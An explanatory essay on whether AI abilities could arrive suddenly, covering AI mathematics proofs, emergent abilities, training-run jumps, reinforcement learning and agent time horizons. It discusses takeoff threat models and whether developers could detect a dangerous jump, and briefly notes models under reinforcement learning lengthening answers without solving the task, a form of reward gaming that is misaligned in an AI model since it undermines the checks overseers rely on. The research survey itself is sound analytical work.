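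More results followed in October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) lists a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and a claimed disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. A third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result in November. It answers half of another Millennium problem and builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

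People contributed more directly to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude then supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. Nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

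These results clearly include the first ingredient, since the systems produced new mathematical arguments. They are harder to interpret as evidence of selection, because Lean did much of the checking. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably contained a solution, and OpenAI suggested its models might have found two different proofs. Either way, the system could produce a proof that passed Lean's check without giving readers a matching explanation.

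Still, Lean can reject a bad step but can't pick a promising one. The written Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and a blind search would be very unlikely to find anything like it, so the model probably had some discernment about which ideas to pursue. A proof of that length also builds many later results on earlier ones, which shows accumulation within a single project.

The results don't establish that a system keeps getting better from one project to the next. In Byrnes's example, the mathematicians leave the building with better judgement as well as finished proofs. A model with fixed weights can read an earlier proof, but reading it does not lastingly improve the model's judgement.

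### Notes are not yet lasting learning

An agent that keeps notes can delete those that turn out to be wrong, which is a simple form of selection. In 2025 Byrnes was unimpressed by learning that lasts only as long as the model's current input, because people can permanently change what they know. Notes narrow that difference, but they change only what the model reads and don't improve its ability to use the information.

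Agents can now run a simulated business for a year, so memory is a less obvious barrier to long work than it was. But trading competently for a year doesn't mean an agent has learned from it. To show Byrnes's third ingredient, the agent would have to handle unfamiliar business problems better at the end of the year than at the start, without developers retraining it or improving its tools.

The page from Yudkowsky and Soares's book site suggests that poor long-term memory and a lack of continual learning may be holding AI back. If so, there is a capability overhang, and fixing these two weaknesses would let AI make fuller use of abilities it already has. The progress with notes suggests that some of the benefit may arrive in stages, as developers improve how agents store and retrieve information. But a reliable way to update a model from its own work could make a larger difference than any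 of these stages.

Byrnes's description therefore looks too pessimistic for mathematics by late 2026, at least for the systems inside AI companies. It remains more plausible for business or law, where no software can verify that a decision is good. At a meeting in London on 29 October, leading mathematicians were already nostalgic for early 2026, when people still led the field. AI changed their work within a year, but we can't tell from a series of announcements whether the underlying ability rose smoothly or jumped.

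### How much one case can show about speed

Mowshowitz offers a good test of Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If human civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely cite this as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. A sudden rise should therefore be at least slight evidence for sudden progress.

How strongly the human rise supports a sudden jump in AI depends on what caused it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that general ability tends to arrive suddenly in learning systems. If the human rise is three times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the estimate should go up to about 43%. But if Pope is right, culture would have produced the rise in either case, and the estimate should stay close to 20%. A reader who is unsure about Pope's account should end up between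 the two figures.

The human case is much less useful for estimating how long a change in AI would take. Yudkowsky describes a takeoff that lasted 50,000 years, or 2,500 generations of 20 years each, with farming beginning about 40,000 years in. This was quick by evolutionary standards, but there is no agreed way to convert generations into AI development time.

If each generation corresponds to one 16-second training step, as in the invented training run described earlier, 2,500 generations take about 11 hours, but if each corresponds to a new model every four months, they take more than 800 years. In Byrnes's comparison, the change happens while AI systems work and learn for themselves, so neither conversion applies. Its duration would depend on how fast the systems run, how many copies there are and how long they must wait for experimental results. The human record is compatible with a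 change that takes hours, weeks or months, or centuries, so a forecast of weeks or months has to come from evidence about these three factors.

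## Do abilities appear suddenly during training?

Evolution is a single case, but researchers can train small language models many times and test them throughout training. They have found many sudden gains, nearly all in narrow skills such as copying a string of text or adding binary numbers.

A gain can be sudden across model sizes, as when a small model fails at arithmetic and a much larger one succeeds. It can also be sudden within one training run, as when Monday's checkpoint fails and Tuesday's succeeds. These don't always happen together. If a large model learned arithmetic steadily over three months while a small one never learned it, the gain would be sudden across sizes but gradual during training.

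For anyone who expects a sharp left turn, abrupt learning within a training run is more worrying than a jump between model sizes, because developers would have to notice it between checkpoints. A jump between sizes could still surprise them, since the previous model would have shown no sign of the ability.

### A claim about size and a reply about scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities are missing in smaller models but appear in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), Wei's team plotted hundreds of test results from model families such as GPT-3 and PaLM against model size. The curves for arithmetic, translation and reasoning stayed low and then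 rose abruptly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from pass-or-fail scoring, which can make smooth improvement look sudden.

For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long, where a token is the unit of text that a model predicts, usually a word or part of one. Suppose also that the test gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, that errors are independent, and that accuracy per token rises by ten percentage points each time the developer doubles the model's size.

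| Model size | Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 16 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |

The first three doublings add less than 11 points to the test score and the last two add about 89, although the underlying skill improves by the same amount with each doubling. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see. The model with 60% accuracy per token would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time.

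The leap still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer. A bank transfer with nine of its ten digits right is useless, and errors compound in the same way in projects with many more steps. But if Schaeffer and his co-authors are right about a particular ability, someone could have predicted the leap by measuring the accuracy of single tokens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring with a pass mark explains some reported cases of sudden abilities, but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in measures that have no pass mark.

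### Jumps without a pass mark

One such measure is loss, the prediction error that training reduces. It can change by any amount, however small.

Two of the best-known jumps involve attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives those earlier tokens. An induction head finds where the current text occurred earlier and copies what came next. If a passage contains A B C and later A B, the head helps the model predict C.

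In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed during a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. According to Barez and colleagues, the team compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th to measure how much the extra context helped the model. That benefit rose sharply in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Olsson's team also modified the network's design so that a single-layer model could form the same mechanism. The model then gained an ability that single-layer models otherwise never develop, which is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement.

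*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern for grammar in BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the fall, some heads began to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. The model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after these links formed. When the researchers penalised the links throughout training, the model's grammar did not improve in this way.

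*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes in a model when an ability jumps. It uses Pythia, a family of small models with 154 saved checkpoints per training run. The models studied had between 14 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections). For each of five sizes, the paper compares ten runs that started from different random values. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

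Researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. The probability stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run, so the rise took less than 1% of training.

Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain this result, though a plot of probability can also hide early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold improvement, but it looks flat on a graph with a linear scale.

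Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task and put them into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance between the two. This is a small capability overhang, because the rest of the earlier network could already use the later attention patterns. But the checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart, so we don't know how long it had been able to do so.

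The timing of the jump differed from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

This helps to connect sudden jumps during training with sudden jumps between model sizes. Suppose a skill arrives all at once in any run that learns it, and that two in ten small models, six in ten medium ones and all the large ones learn it before training ends. A researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see a leap from complete failure to complete success, while the average over ten models of each size would rise steadily from 20% to 60% to 100%.

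Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial sequences whose length they could control. Longer sequences made the plateau longer and the improvement sharper, even though the underlying rule stayed the same. With the longest sequences, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the right positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of length. This is the finding most relevant to execution, because an agent on a long project also has to find a few relevant details in a long history.

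This finding is limited because each of the main tests used a single question. Performance on different questions from the same task jumped at different times, so a score averaged over many questions would rise more gradually. All the models were also small by current standards.

Abilities can also appear at similar points in different training runs. Chen and colleagues compared three BERT runs, and the jumps came at about the same point in each. Barez and colleagues cite another comparison in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. Grammar helps with almost every sentence, which may be why models learn it at more consistent times than they learn to copy an arbitrary string.

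### Progress behind a flat curve

A model can still be learning during a plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten problems with known solutions, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a network of linked points. Over 18,544 training runs, they varied model size and the amounts of data and computation. In six of the ten problems, the best achievable loss barely improved over a wide range of computation and then fell quickly. They saw the same pattern within single runs.

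Naidu and colleagues knew how to solve each problem, so they could look inside the models for the intermediate results. To add two numbers, for example, a model has to keep track of the digit it carries from one column to the next. The researchers used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes detected the carried digit, at least for the early columns, before the loss began to fall. The researchers call such results quiet features because they form without improving the final answer.

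The researchers removed these features to check whether the models used them. Without the carried digit, accuracy fell by 41.2 percentage points on 16-digit sums and 75.1 points on 64-digit sums. Removing the model's record of the next input digit had a much less consistent effect. Accuracy did not change at 16 digits, fell by 92.7 points at 32 and fell by only 6.4 points at 64.

The sudden fall in loss was therefore the end of a longer process. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a warning, but Naidu and colleagues knew which intermediate results to look for, and nobody developing general systems has an equivalent list for an ability like running a business.

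Hong and Hong looked for a hidden change in ordinary text instead. They trained a small model (3.6 million parameters) to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the run with five different starting points. The average length of its correctly spelled words stayed near 1.5 characters and then rose to about 2.5. Several statistics on how regularly words appeared also changed direction around epochs (rounds of training) 230 to 250 of 600, while the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

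This study is weaker evidence of a jump than the Pythia results. The range of correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400, a quarter of the whole run. The model also wrote mainly by choosing the most likely next character. This creates a kind of threshold, because a small change in the probabilities can change which character is chosen and greatly alter the text. The study does show that a smooth loss curve can accompany a visible change in what a model writes.

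### Planning a few words ahead

Researchers have also begun to look inside models for planning, which is different from the skills above. Under the strict definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model plans a word if something inside it represents that word in advance, causes the model to write it later, and shapes the text in between so that the word fits. Hanna and Ameisen call the last part backward planning because the model has to work back from its goal.

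In their simplest test, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over the more common "a". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, and the models in between improved smoothly with size.

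The researchers found features in the models that represented the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them to five times their normal level greatly improved the answers of models that had failed, including those with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The medium-sized models therefore already had a weak version of the mechanism.

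Rhyming couplets require planning slightly further ahead. Earlier research had found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" and then write a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 opening lines. The largest model completed about 60% of its couplets with a proper rhyme. When the researchers changed the rhyme it had chosen in advance, it switched to the new one about 40% of the time. The rest of the line, however, became no better suited to the new rhyme, so the model was choosing a rhyme in advance but doing little to prepare for it.

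Two other studies suggest that size helps but doesn't guarantee the ability. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measured how much more accurately a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break than from the next position. In Google's Gemma-3 family, this difference rose steadily from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. However, a probe can read information that the model never uses, so this evidence doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

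These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show whether planning arrived suddenly in any of them. They are evidence against a single mechanism for all planning, because Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. They think models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that most reduce their loss.

They also suggest a reason for planning to come late. During pretraining, a model predicts the next word of a text someone else wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text still supplies the correct "an", and the model can continue as if it had planned. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation does more harm. If they're right, planning might improve fastest in post-training.

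### How reinforcement learning can lengthen an answer

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly post-training can change what a model does. Its main task is parity, in which the model has to give the product of a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. Changing any one number reverses the answer, so looking at only part of the list doesn't help. It is extremely hard for a neural network to learn to give the answer in a single step, but it becomes easy if the model multiplies the numbers one at a time and writes down each running product.

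The researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 50 numbers. Three-quarters of the training examples gave only the final answer after the list, and the rest included all the running totals. After millions of examples, the models still gave a one-token answer when they chose their most likely output, and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Within a few rounds, accuracy rose to 100% and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50.

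The explanation is surprisingly simple. Text prediction had already taught the models to produce both kinds of answer, in about the same proportions as the training examples. Long answers were nearly always right and short ones were right half the time. If a model then trains only on its own correct answers, long ones make up a larger share of its training material than before. When *p* is the share of long answers in one round, the share in the next is

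2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This doubles the odds of a long answer each time. The table applies the formula to a model that initially gives long answers 5% of the time.

| Rounds of reinforcement learning | Share of long answers | Accuracy when the model samples its answers | Accuracy when it always picks the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | about 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | about 50% |
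| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | about 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | about 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

The last column jumps because the model can either stop or continue after its first token, and continuing becomes more likely once long answers make up more than a third of the total. Someone who looked only at the model's most likely answer would see no progress for three rounds and then a perfect result, even though a sample of a few hundred answers would show long, correct ones becoming more common all along.

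Even a very rare ability can become common in few rounds. If one answer in a million is long at the start, the formula puts the share of long answers above one third after 19 rounds. The process could still take a lot of computation, because each round would need an enormous number of attempts to include any long answers.

The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can quickly bring out an ability that a model already has. It held for multiplying five-digit numbers, where accuracy could rise from almost zero to 100%, and in a less artificial test with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model made by Meta. The researchers trained the Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included worked solutions. Reinforcement learning soon raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen worked solutions for every problem.

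When the researchers began reinforcement learning on the parity task too early, some models wrote longer answers without learning to solve the task.

Such a fast change is less likely for a long project than for parity. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the pretraining data already contains complete and correct demonstrations, even if they are rare. That is plausible for school mathematics but less so for a month-long project, because people seldom write down every decision, mistake and repair. Business decisions also lack the quick, reliable check that parity answers have.

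### Could developers see a jump coming?

The 2022 post *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* takes a hopeful view. The ten-token answer and the parity task give it some support, since in both a steady improvement comes before the visible leap. Developers who measured that improvement would have a warning.

Researchers have looked for warning signs of a new ability in three main ways. They can measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of counting right answers. They can look for internal structure that forms before the ability does, as Chen and colleagues found with grammar and Naidu and colleagues found with addition. They can also give a weaker model some training in the skill to see whether it is close to acquiring it. Barez and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues (2024) used this last method to predict whether an ability would appear in models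 trained with up to four times as much computation.

That is a real forecast about larger models, based on small ones. Most of the evidence on internal signs is weaker. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in nearly every case studied the completed mechanism first and then searched earlier checkpoints for traces of it. They already knew that a jump had happened and where to look. No one had yet shown that the same signs could predict a broad and potentially dangerous ability before it appeared.

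Random timing limits what even a good method could predict. The Pythia results suggest that developers could train many small models to estimate how likely a model of a given size is to learn a skill, and roughly when, though they could not predict the exact point in training. A company also trains its largest model only once, and that run may be unusual.

A forecast of whether an ability will appear could still be useful without a date. If results from small models suggest that a skill will probably appear in the second half of a run, developers can put precautions in place before the halfway point and test more often from then on. The danger is greater for an ability that nobody thought to test for, because a smooth overall loss curve would not reveal it. Many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

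### From a copied string to a month-long project

The clearest jumps within a training run are in skills for predicting one token or solving one short problem. A month-long project requires many skills, and it isn't obvious whether combining them would make the ability to complete such a project emerge more gradually or more suddenly.

Suppose a set of projects draws on ten skills, each of which appears suddenly at a random time during a training run. If each new skill lets the model finish a few more projects, its score will rise in ten modest steps. If every project requires all ten skills, the score will stay at zero until the last one appears, on average about 91% of the way through the run, and then jump. This is another case of capability overhang, but this time developers could find nine of the ten skills before the jump.

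The experiments on long tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. On the chained mathematics problems of Motwani and colleagues, for example, models improved unevenly and did not leap to near perfection. In real projects, an agent can also make up for some weaknesses, such as by keeping notes if its memory is poor. Both facts make several partial gains seem more likely than one large jump, though neither rules out a jump in a skill that has no substitute.

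None of these studies tracked a large model's ability to complete long projects across training checkpoints. Tests that take days would lag behind the checkpoints, so researchers would have to rely on shorter tasks. A model might improve on shorter tasks well before or well after it became able to complete long projects.

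## How do small gains in reliability become long tasks completed?

A model that makes fewer mistakes at each step can finish much longer tasks, even if it gains no new skill. Its accuracy per step may rise smoothly and at a slowing rate while the length of task it can complete rises steeply.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. To find how many steps it can complete with a success rate of *s*, set *p*<sup>n</sup> equal to *s* and take the logarithm of both sides:

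*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The middle column of the table uses a success rate of 50%.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Going from 90% to 98% accuracy adds fewer than 30 steps, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

When accuracy is high, the number of steps in a task that a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. Suppose a model's step accuracy rises from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9%, 98.9% and then 99.5%. The task length doubles with each gain, from 8 steps to 128, even though each gain in accuracy is only about half as large as the one before.

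The formula doesn't determine how long each halving of the error rate takes. If developers halve it every seven months, the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every seven months. If they could halve it every two weeks, a model that could complete 69 steps would complete about 4,400 twelve weeks later, which would be a smooth fast transition with no new mechanism.

### Adding numbers without losing count

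Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and then tested how real models behave on long tasks. To measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary contained the necessary knowledge and the sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

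The researchers tested seven models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task didn't require any extra knowledge.

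The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They had difficulty keeping a running total while doing both. Motwani and colleagues found a similar skill, tracking intermediate results, in chained mathematics problems.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, although the formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of each model's earlier answers and varied the share that were wrong. Even with a perfect record, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline. But models of every size did worse as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the researchers only checked whether the model had updated its previous total correctly. The models may have continued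 the pattern of mistakes because they were trained to continue text.

This effect cannot shorten the tasks in the formula, because the first mistake counts as failure there. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent could still finish after one mistake but not after the string of mistakes that follows. The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents, and judged that something similar had happened in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test.

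Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because they did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

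In another test, the researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the formula's assumptions held, the last two results would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would make the list five times as long.

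R1 had learned a new way of working, so small gains in reliability alone do not explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models. Models can therefore become able to complete long tasks through steady improvement, a change of method, or both.

The test is also much simpler than a real project. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model can split a list into parts and add them up separately, and an agent with a calculator would hardly need to do the sums itself. The turn-by-turn version prevents this splitting, because the model gets each word only after answering the previous one.

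### A half-life for AI agents

Real projects don't divide neatly into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), measures a task's length in minutes of human work. Its data came from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR had estimated how long skilled people needed for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and tested agents on the same ones.

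Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant, so that each minute of the task is as risky as any other. A "minute" here is the amount of work a person does in a minute. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. This is the same equation as for radioactive decay, so *h* is the agent's half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which means a risk of about 1.2% in each minute.

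In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

It also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

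People did not fit the model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would have been about 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (The paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

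### Testing the prediction on Claude Opus 4.5

The 0.32 prediction is too high for AI agents in general. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the ratio of 80% horizons to 50% horizons was about 0.2.

The difference was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to METR's statement, reproduced in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. That is about 0.09 times its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. These figures come from METR's original set of 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, so its results shouldn't be combined with them.

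Some of the difference may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that range and the 80% horizon were unchanged, the ratio would be 0.25, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The kind of task also mattered. A commenter on the forum post noted that Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours, most of which involved cybersecurity. If difficulty depended only on length, the model would not have done worse on the shorter tasks.

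### Does an agent become less likely to fail as it goes on?

Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard to change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)<sup>κ</sup>)

Here *λ* sets the overall time scale, and *κ* determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, as in Ord's model, falls if *κ* is below 1, and rises if *κ* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task.

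This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He put the typical value of *κ* for AI agents at about 0.6. The table applies three values of *κ* to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Value of *κ* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 97 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 6% |
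| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 45 minutes | 16 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 31% |

An agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, but worse on short ones. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would fit a value of about 0.48, between the values for the typical agent and for people. Ord had expected something like this and was puzzled when the fitted value was similar to those of other agents. He thought the data for a single model might be too noisy.

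The 99% column can't be taken literally, because no one has measured success rates on tasks lasting a fifth of a second. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data about as well as his, but according to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. That uncertainty matters for any job where one failure in a hundred is too many.

### Hard tasks can look like a falling hazard

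Both analyses compare tasks of different lengths, and no one observed the hazard changing within a single task. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard seem to fall.

For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. An agent completes about 59% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the agent would complete 12% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 38%, nearly all of them easy. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

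METR's data contain a mixture of tasks that a model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

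Small gains in reliability should help an agent with tasks that it sometimes completes. They are less likely to help with a task that it fails every time, because that task probably requires an ability the agent lacks.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks. The same curve could come from falling, constant or rising hazards, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

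Repeated runs of the same task also help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an otherwise similar two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task is harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao found that, for the leading models, succeeding twice was typically only as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises.

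The evidence that the hazard rises is tentative. The rise was most consistent in METR's original data, where it appeared for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In the newer data, it disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mixture of difficulty as short ones. If long tasks are harder for AI, the hazard will seem to rise even when it does not. Researchers could settle this by testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

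### Where long tasks go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents based on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 worked with websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success rates usually held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The formula instead predicts the largest drop at the start. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each subtask would complete 90% of tasks with one subtask, 81% with two, 73% with three and 66% with four. But an added subtask could require several actions, so the sharp drop may partly reflect how the researchers built the tasks.

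They then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, including planning errors, forgotten instructions and the build-up of earlier mistakes. On 40 runs, its labels agreed well with one human expert's, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed less with each other, scoring 0.61, so the exact share of each type is uncertain. The examples still show what the simple formula leaves out.

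The formula assumes that any mistake makes the task fail, but an agent can often notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then causes failure, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task. Without repairs, it would have the same chance of completing a 69-step task. Better error correction can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long without any gain in step accuracy.

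But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent doesn't notice and continues with commands that depend on the failed one.

When later steps depend on an earlier one, a single mistake can affect them all. Suppose an agent builds a database table, forgets to exclude deleted records, and uses the table in all its later analyses. Every result will be too high, even if the later steps are correct in themselves. Checking the table before reusing it could save the project, while many checks afterwards might find nothing wrong with the individual calculations.

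An agent can carry out each action perfectly and still fail because its plan puts them in the wrong order. For example, an agent moving a database might delete the backup before the transfer finishes. If the transfer then fails, the agent has nothing to restore. Wang and colleagues consider early planning errors especially damaging because they can turn a mistake the agent could have repaired into one it can't.

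They doubt that more capable base models will solve these problems without better ways to check plans and remember instructions. Their agents used models from 2025, so the results do not tell us how often newer ones fail in these ways. But the distinction between planning and execution also affects how suddenly progress could come. If an agent's plan is sound with probability *q*, its chance of completing the task is

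*q* × *p*<sup>n</sup>

If only 40% of an agent's plans are sound, it can't reach a 50% success rate on tasks of any length, however accurate its steps are. If its step accuracy is 99.9% and the share of sound plans rises to 80%, it can complete 470-step tasks half the time. Part of that jump comes from measuring task length at a 50% success rate, since the agent's success rate on a 100-step task only doubles, from 36% to 72%.

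## How fast has the ability grown, and could the rest take weeks or months?

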